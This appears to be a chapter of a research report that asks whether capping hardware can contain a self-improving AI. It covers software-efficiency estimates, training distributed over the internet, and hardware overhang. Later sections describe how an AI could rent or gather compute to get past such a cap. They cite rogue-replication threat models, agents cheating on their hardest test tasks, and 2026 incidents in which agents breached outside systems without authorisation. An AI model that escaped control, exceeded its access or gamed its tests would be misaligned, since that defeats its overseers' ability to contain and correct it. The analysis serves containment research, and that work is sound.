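Researchers measure how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows by fixing a level of capability and tracking the compute needed to reach it. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with half the FLOP, it is twice as efficient. The factor by which efficiency grows each year is *s*. If *s* is 3, a training job that takes 900 chips today will take 300 of the same chips next year and 100 the year after.

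Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated *s* from about 230 language models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. For each model they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Larger models with more training text have a lower loss, roughly according to this formula:

loss = a / P^α + b / D^β

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms as if they increased *P* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to *P* × *D*, so the two percentages together give the yearly saving in compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes *s* about 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which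 puts *s* between 1.8 and 5.

That calculation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who built the model of AI research discussed above together with Wu, has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, accepts that the true growth might be up to nine times slower.

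A later study used a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute, *F*:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the software is. Models in the same family share a training method, so *k* can be estimated by comparing small and large models within a family. Across three of Meta's Llama families, *k* averaged 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

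The result is very sensitive to *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family would make *s* about 4, while using only Llama 3.1 would make it about 20. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper tracks the record for the least training compute used to reach that level, among models released between 2023 and 2025. It then fits a line through the successive records to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold.

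Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is precise. The full version of MIRI's post includes a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used roughly a tenth of the training compute of a model the company had released about seven and a half months earlier, but outperformed it. That is a gain of about 40-fold a year.

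### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured catch-up, which is how much the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Catching up is easier than going first because developers know that the goal is possible and can use the first model to generate training data for the next. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because the smaller model's compute total does not include the compute used for the larger one.

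The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, in which developers teach the pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason step by step. MIRI's scores include the benefits of post-training, but its compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. They also leave out the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so it partly replaces training compute with running compute. An AI on a small computer would have to use that computer for both post-training and running the model.

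Estimates of software progress also depend on the test used. An earlier study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that this result depends on the score chosen. Early models can reach a low score with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. They might have needed an enormous amount to reach a high score, in which case algorithms get nearly all the credit. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A critic of MIRI's post raised this problem but still predicted a nearly 13-fold gain over the following year, compared with MIRI's forecast of 20-fold.

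The price of running models gives another estimate of software gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the gain from algorithms was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists this figure beside the eight-month halving time and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement between these figures is less reassuring than it looks, because savings in pre-training and savings in running costs are different quantities and could easily have differed widely.

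| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, judged by text prediction | 3 | 1.8 to 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, judged by 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a known capability | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

The catch-up rates apply to a limit meant to keep an existing capability off small machines. They probably overstate what a seed AI could do if it were the first to approach superintelligence, because it would have no stronger model to imitate. The lower figures are a better guide in that case, though they reflect the work of thousands of researchers with growing budgets.

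### Whether the gains need large machines

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found evidence against it.

They began with a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the benefits of some improvements evidently overlap. With generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total gain came to about 76 times. The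 trend in the 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to find the missing gains. They compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design that has replaced them in nearly all language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest score, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better score that took more compute. Its advantage grew with scale, while the smaller improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested.

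Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave the following decomposition:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Spending less of the compute on bigger models and more on extra training text saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else saved a factor of 2.6.

The product is about 3,360. The first two changes both depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law. A 20-fold gain over ten years makes *s* about 1.35.

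This is the best evidence in favour of a hardware limit, because it suggests that a system on small hardware would miss most of the gains. But 10^16 FLOP is so little computation that an RTX 4090 running at full speed on 32-bit numbers performs it in a little over two minutes. In a year the same card performs more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the 2023 budget, so an AI that ran on one gaming card for a year could benefit from much of the scale-dependent progress. A Raspberry Pi 4B performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in a year. The protection therefore applies mainly to limits around the level of a hobbyist board like the Pi.

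#### How far to trust the experiments

The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 come from extrapolating to at least 10,000 times more compute. Epoch AI considers this a serious weakness because the effect of scale might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that people have spent years learning how to train Transformers well, and that similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

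Older data do not settle whether algorithms change the benefit of scale. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula that included such a change, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. Their 2025 study had too little data to test the question in detail.

Better training data could explain much of the remaining progress. Anson Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet its design is not very different. Developers have also replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and artificial text aimed at the skills they want. Distillation can help even more. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. Ho also notes that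 models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

An owner can control some of these gains by choosing what data the AI receives. If its training data came from a larger model, the AI would benefit from hardware outside the limit. Without a larger model to learn from, it would have to produce better data with its own processors, which is possible but leaves less compute for everything else.

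#### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on which older design researchers use for comparison. For example, each model in a series of modern Transformers might be trained with more compute than the last. All of them use mixture of experts, a refinement that activates only part of the model for each word and makes training about twice as efficient. The series gains about 63% a year over an LSTM, an older kind of network, because the models keep growing and the Transformer's advantage grows with model size. Its advantage over a plain Transformer stays twofold, so the yearly gain by that comparison is zero.

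A seed AI built today would start with a Transformer or something better, so it could not gain again from the switch from LSTMs. On fixed hardware, it also could not get the 63% a year that comes from training ever larger models. To make rapid progress, it would have to find new methods that work well at its own scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results show that such methods were rare between 2012 and 2023, but developers in that period had good reason to look for methods that worked on ever larger machines.

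### What fits on one graphics card

Models that people can run at home are a more direct test of what software can get from limited hardware. Epoch AI compared the best models at each date with the best openly available ones that would fit on a single gaming graphics card. It assumed about 4 bits per parameter, which allows roughly 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. In data up to August 2025, the home models matched the leading ones six to 12 months later.

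| Test | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users who compare answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI lists GPT-4, as of June 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill the memory of about 38 RTX 4090 graphics cards. Ten months later, Microsoft released Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters and fits easily on one card. It slightly outscored GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, but users still clearly preferred GPT-4's answers. No model that would fit on one card overtook GPT-4 in user votes until Google's Gemma 2 27B did in June 2024. Better software had reduced the memory requirement as well as the computation, but less dramatically than the science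 test suggested.

The true delay is probably somewhat longer than the average because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. *How far behind are open models* found that open models of any size were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The leading models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and the delay may have changed.

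These models run on one card, but their developers used more than one to train them. The comparison also includes a card upgrade from 24 to 32 gigabytes. It is therefore weak evidence of how far an AI could get if it were confined to a single graphics card from the start. It is much more relevant to an owner who runs a finished model on a small machine and relies on the machine's size for safety. In these data, a one-card limit delayed access to the best models' abilities by only six to 12 months.

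### What AI has achieved on a fixed task

AI systems already find some of these savings themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats whenever it releases a model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The average speed-up was about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

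The starting code, the goal and the checks stayed the same, so the test is a fair comparison between models. Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speed-up, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If the faster program did the same arithmetic on the same hardware, the original used at most about 2% of the hardware's capacity. A contained AI could make such savings only once per program, and developers of large models have already made many of them.

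The test also leaves out much of AI research, such as choosing a problem, inventing a new way of learning, and finding out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. Anthropic reports another experiment in which Claude agents chose their own methods for studying how a weak AI could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. Their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models, but that failure would matter less for a seed AI on a small machine, which would need methods that work at small scale.

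Anthropic's research as a whole has sped up far less than the test scores have risen. In a March 2026 poll, its research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude is also worse at choosing research directions than at writing code. When researchers had already made a strong choice about what to do next, another copy of Claude judged Claude's suggestion better than theirs only about 20% of the time.

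### Combining chips and software

The effects of faster chips and better software multiply. If a training job takes *N₀* chips today, the number it will take after *t* years to finish in the same time is:

N(t) = N₀ / (h × s)^t

Here *h* is the factor by which a chip's speed grows each year, and *s* is the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed each year. Suppose the job takes 100,000 chips and chips stop improving (*h* = 1). If *s* is 3, the compute it needs falls by a factor of 3^8, or 6,561, in eight years, so the job then takes 16 chips.

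The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last column assumes that chips also become 36% faster each year, as Rahman found for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Yearly software gain | Chips needed after 4 years, with no chip progress | Years until one chip is enough, with no chip progress | Years until one chip is enough, with faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | Never | 37 |
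| 1.35 (possible rate at small scale) | 30,000 | 38 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,235 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 78 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

At the lowest rate, software and chips contribute about equally. At a gain of 6 or more, chip improvements hardly matter, so freezing chip technology would delay progress by less than a year.

The formula assumes that *s* stays constant while the machine shrinks from 100,000 chips to one, but *s* should fall along the way if the gains depend on scale. It also assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips, that the program's memory shrinks as quickly as its computation, and that somebody keeps finding improvements. In *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a commenter argues that most past improvements would never have happened if the price of compute had stayed the same, because researchers could not have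 afforded the trial and error behind them. A seed AI working alone on fixed hardware would also be short of compute for trial and error. Other researchers would not be, and the AI could use their discoveries if its owner let it read their papers.

A limit in FLOP/s depends on *s* but not on chip progress. Suppose the lowest dangerous speed today is 10^15 FLOP/s and the owner wants a limit that will still be safe in ten years. If *s* is 1.35, the limit must be about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly below the speed of an RTX 4090. If *s* is 3, it must be about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a Raspberry Pi 4B. If *s* is 6, it must be about a tenth of the speed of a Cray-1. If *s* is 16, it must be about 900 FLOP/s, far slower than a Commodore 64. That is hard to believe, so catch-up rates that high presumably cannot last a decade.

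An owner could avoid guessing so far ahead by starting with a higher limit and removing chips every year. If *s* is 3, the owner would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining hardware each year just to keep the risk constant, and would have to notice if the AI found improvements faster than that.

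## Whether the system could obtain more hardware

The fourth premise of the containment argument is that the AI cannot get more hardware from elsewhere. If it could, an owner who removed chips every year to offset better software would gain nothing, because the AI could replace them. How much this premise matters depends on how much hardware an AI could get and how much that hardware would help it.

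### Why more hardware serves almost any goal

An AI could have a reason to acquire more computers simply because they would help it achieve its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it choose better moves, so unless its designers took special care, it would have a reason to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines. Nick Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, including resources. An AI whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis could use any number of extra processors to search for a proof.

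The argument assumes that the AI plans ahead and that extra hardware is worth the effort of getting. A program that sorts a list will finish long before more processors could help. A seed AI has a stronger reason than most systems to seek more hardware, because it can use compute at every stage of improving itself.

Current models may not need long-term goals to behave this way. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary on METR's 2026 study of AI agents inside AI companies, attributes the behavior to training, in which developers reward models for solving problems aggressively with whatever means they can find. METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent with too little compute for its task could try to obtain more as another way to complete it.

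Trazzi and Yampolskiy write that limiting an AI's initial hardware does not really restrict it if it can buy more online, but they assume that other safeguards prevent this. They also argue that an AI no smarter than a person would not be manipulative enough to persuade people to change its code. That argument gives little reassurance about hardware, since people of ordinary intelligence routinely rent computers.

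The owner may also decide to raise the limit. If the AI earns money or produces good research, its owner has a reason to give it more hardware, and the AI doesn't have to escape or deceive anyone to get it.

### What an income would rent

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. Servers and cluster equipment double that to about $50,000 per chip. To recover this over four years, a data centre would have to charge about $1,050 a month per chip, before electricity and profit. If it charged $1,500 a month, that would be about $2 an hour.

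At about $1,500 a month per H100, an AI with an income of $100,000 a month could rent about 67 of them. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest data centres, had computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That is about 4,500 times as much as the AI could rent, and renting it would cost $450 million a month.

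At 40% utilisation, the 67 chips would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the training of DeepSeek-V3 and an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, so the chips would need about four years to train DeepSeek-V3 and nearly 80 to train GPT-5. But they could run a large model immediately. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s with some room for working data. The AI could therefore run eight copies of a model that size, each handling many conversations at once.

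An AI that went from one H100 to 67 would improve itself about eight times as fast, according to a rough estimate from the model of AI research discussed earlier. The estimate assumes that λ, which measures how well research can proceed in parallel, is 0.5.

Tight limits are also the cheapest to break. An AI confined to an RTX 4090 could more than triple its memory by moving to a rented H100 for $1,500 a month. A system that used the whole New Carlisle data center would need hundreds of millions of dollars a month just to double its hardware. The low limits most likely to prevent superintelligence therefore depend most on the AI being unable to spend money or use other machines.

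Rented chips are one of three broad kinds of hardware an AI might use. Home computers are another. Pluralis, a company that organises training over the internet, has used more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors in one run. The table compares both kinds with a large data centre.

| | Rented AI chips | Scattered home machines | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 67 H100s for $100,000 a month | Over 1,700 graphics processors in one Pluralis run | About 300,000 H100-equivalents |
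| Cost | $1,500 per chip each month | Depends on what the owners ask | About $15 billion to buy, at H100 prices |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 24 GB for an RTX 4090 | 80 GB for an H100 |
| Speed of links between machines | 400 gigabits per second or more, if in one cluster | About 0.06 gigabits per second for uploads | 400 gigabits per second or more |

The gap in connection speed is the widest, at more than 6,000-fold.

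### Why scattered machines suit copies better than training

A trained model needs very little internet bandwidth. A model with 28 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 14 gigabytes, which an average American home connection can download in about six minutes. Each machine can then run its own copy, and the copies need to exchange only text.

The copies have to be small, though. A trillion-parameter model would need the memory of 21 RTX 4090s. If those cards were in different homes, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of a tenth of a second between homes, each token would take about two seconds. A network of home machines is therefore better suited to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds, than to a single mind of higher quality.

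Training a larger model is much harder to spread across computers in different places. In the usual method, each machine uses part of a batch of examples to calculate how the parameters should change. All the machines then combine their results before starting the next batch. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI calculates that this exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years at that rate.

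Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data between sites. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. The sites can also send only the largest changes, in very low precision, and keep the rest for later rounds. These savings make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the average of several good solutions may be worse than any of them. Going from one site to eight lowers performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third. Epoch AI estimates by simple extrapolation that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

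Memory is another limit. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model, so adding sites lets the network process more text but not train a bigger model. Rahman simulated the combined effect for sites of 16 high-end chips each, with links of 100 megabits per second and up to about two years of training. In all three cases below, the largest practical model had 160 billion parameters.

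| Number of sites | Equivalent compute in a single cluster (FLOP) | Share of the network's arithmetic that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 58% |
| 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 101 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10% |

Tripling the hardware from 34 sites to 101 therefore gains only about a fifth. Much of the loss comes from training a small model on far more text than is efficient. An AI short of hardware might accept some of that loss, because a small, heavily trained model takes less compute to run. The figures are uncertain, since Rahman based the main penalties on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

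Some kinds of training are easier to spread across separate machines. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. Making the attempts only requires running copies of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project by the company Prime Intellect, in which more than 800 machines helped to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that adjusted the parameters. A seed AI would start with a trained model and might use this kind of training to improve it without training a larger one.

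### The largest training runs over the internet

The best-documented large run trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants changed during the run, with at most 20 contributing to each round and at least 70 taking part overall. Each site trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so communication took little of its time.

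The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre and released in 2023. But the participants used data-centre chips rather than home computers, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5.

Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a rival company, claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections. Parameter counts alone are not enough to determine which run was larger, because compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on. In March 2026, 0G Labs began training the model again in public and promised to release the results.

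Networks that do include home machines are much smaller. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter test from September 2026 that trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which took about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis divides each model among several machines, so no machine has to hold all of it. A snapshot of the company's 8-billion-parameter run showed utilisation of 20.5%, compared with 40% for a similar model in a single cluster. Pluralis itself operated 92% of the computing power, and outside contributors supplied the other 8%.

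Since 2020, the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest data-centre runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips, though it considers the technical problems solvable.

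Large companies are working on those problems for their own reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant data centres without keeping all the chips closely synchronised. Such methods would be most useful to an AI that already had several large groups of chips, since they don't increase the number of chips it can get.

### From METR's analysis to the incidents of 2026

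In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered AI agents that escape human control, earn money, acquire computing power and run more copies of themselves while avoiding shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but left open how much danger it would add. The analysis was mostly about abilities that AI systems did not have at the time.

Those abilities have since improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of the tasks involved, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

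UK AISI still considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. A real attempt would also have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success and any failure ended the attempt, about 13% of attempts would succeed. An AI that could retry after a failure would succeed more often.

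The tests took place in sealed environments, often with simulated versions of outside services. UK AISI designed them mainly to show when a model lacks a necessary skill, and does not claim that a model passing every test could replicate by itself. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. The results are more than a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since.

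In 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. There is no public evidence that any of these agents gained lasting computing power. In its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. This fits the explanation that training produced the behaviour better than the idea that an AI sets out to accumulate hardware.

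The incidents are still evidence against the fourth premise. Developers meant to confine these agents, but the agents got out in pursuit of ordinary tasks. A seed AI that benefited directly from extra hardware would have a stronger reason to keep any it reached.

### Whether an escaped system would be starved of hardware

An escaped AI would have much less hardware than the companies it had escaped from. The best chips are mostly in large data centres, whose owners pay for the electricity and have reason to notice unexplained use. Volunteers' computers would not make up the difference. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 2,500 H100s and less than 1% of New Carlisle's. Meanwhile, the developers would keep growing. With more chips, they could run more copies of equally good models, train better ones, and use both to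 search for the escaped system.

An AI that paid people for computing power could gather far more hardware than one that relied on volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin miners, who take part for profit, own about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt. An escaped AI would need an enormous income to attract that much hardware, so the comparison is more useful as an argument against relying on hardware scarcity for ever than as evidence of a current danger.

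Falling hardware requirements are a more serious problem for the starvation argument. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 300,000 H100s today and an AI can never obtain more than 67. At the rates of software improvement discussed earlier, 67 chips would be enough in less than eight years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and in 28 years if it falls only 1.35-fold a year. A finished model also keeps its abilities after it escapes, so a shortage of chips would slow its growth but not make it harmless.

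Starving an escaped AI of hardware keeps it behind its competitors, while a hardware limit is supposed to keep it below a fixed level of ability. The AI could still have thousands of times less hardware than the leading laboratories and pass that level as the amount of hardware needed to reach it fell. If a laboratory had already passed that level, the attempt to prevent superintelligence would have failed, but the escaped AI would at least face a stronger rival. If every laboratory had obeyed the limit, the escaped AI might have no stronger rival.

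## Building early on scarce hardware or late on plentiful hardware

An AI that got past its hardware limit could use only chips that already existed. If the first dangerous system arrived while suitable chips were rare, it would gain little by breaking the limit, but it could gain a great deal if chips were plentiful. The value of a hardware limit therefore depends partly on when people build the AI, and some researchers have argued for this reason that building it early would be safer.

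### What a hardware overhang is

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large amounts of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as someone develops the software. Let *H* be the hardware people could quickly turn over to a new AI, and *h* the hardware one copy needs with the software known at the time. *H*/*h* is the number of copies that could run at once. If it is close to one, there is no overhang, and if it is a million, the overhang is enormous.

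Unused software improvements can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 chips and its developer has 1,000. If the AI finds a way to run on ten chips, the developer can run 100 copies without buying more. *h* has fallen while *H* has stayed the same. Some writers also call this room for improvement an overhang, but a limit on chips can only restrict *H*.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" in another sense, to mean how far leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially by scaling up training. A world can have spare hardware for running copies of a finished AI (a running overhang) without much room to enlarge the biggest training run quickly (a training overhang). *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that researchers use several definitions without specifying which, and recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

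### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with several AI researchers' forecast that processing power greater than the brain's would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would follow within about two more, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the software step, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the program.

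Anders Sandberg took that criticism seriously. In Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he gave with Carl Shulman, he notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Perhaps the necessary ideas have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year would achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. The rest of the argument asks what would happen if software were easy to develop, and what would happen if it were hard:

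1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with its hardware, because the AI can run faster, think more powerfully or exist in more copies.
2. If the software is easy, researchers will have it before the hardware is cheap. The first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford.
3. That leaves hardly any hardware for more copies, so an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as manufacturers add computing power.
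4. If the software is hard, hardware will keep improving long after it passes the human level.
5. When the software finally arrives, its builders can immediately run many copies, or faster and bigger versions, and the explosion may be sudden.

An early transition should therefore be gradual, and a late one should be sharp. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) makes the same point about speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware already available when the software is ready may let an AI think far faster than a person does.

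The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving whatever happens to software. It also assumes that the AI's software is more or less finished when the AI is first built, though a seed AI would keep improving it.

### The same AI in two worlds

Suppose researchers build an AI that works as well and as fast as a good human researcher. One world has enough hardware to run ten copies, and another has enough for 10 million. Each world also has 1,000 human AI researchers.

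In the small world, the AI adds 1% to the research workforce. If λ, the measure of how well research can proceed in parallel, is 0.5, and research requires only thinking, progress speeds up by about half a percent. In the large world, the workforce grows 10,000-fold and progress becomes about 100 times as fast. That figure is too high if experiments are a bottleneck, but the speedups in the two worlds would still differ greatly.

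The world with plentiful hardware could also run fewer, faster copies, as far as the program allowed. Ten thousand copies at 1,000 times human speed would use the same total computation as ten million at human speed, and each would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

The small world would eventually catch up. If its hardware doubled every two years, roughly the pace people had in mind in 2010, it would take 40 years to reach 10 million copies. If its hardware tripled every year, it would take 12 to 13 years, or just over six if better software also cut the hardware each copy needed by a factor of three every year. Scarce hardware delays growth here, but the length of the delay depends on how fast the software improves, which Shulman and Sandberg's argument leaves out.

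Now suppose the owner limits the AI to ten copies in both worlds. As long as the limit holds, the AI can do the same work in either. If the limit fails, the AI in the small world gains nothing, since it already has all the hardware. In the large world, the AI could run 100,000 copies if it got hold of 1% of the hardware.

### Which world this is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. This measure ignores differences in memory, and most of the underlying sales estimates could be wrong by a factor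 of about 1.5 in either direction.

The number of copies of a human-level AI that these chips could run depends on how much computation each copy needs. The next table uses Carlsmith's estimates for the brain and assumes an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s, about its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The last column uses the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025.

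| Speed needed for one copy (FLOP/s) | Carlsmith's view | Copies on all 16 million | Copies on OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of the main range | 1.6 billion | 174 million |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 16 million | 1.7 million |
| 10^17 | Top of the main range | 160,000 | 17,000 |
| 10^21 | Under 10% chance that more is required | 16 | 1 |

In practice, chips run well below their top speed, so the true numbers might be a third of these or less. Even so, on Carlsmith's middle figure, the present world is close to the one with hardware for 10 million copies. It resembles the world with hardware for ten only if a human-level AI needs something like 10^21 FLOP/s.

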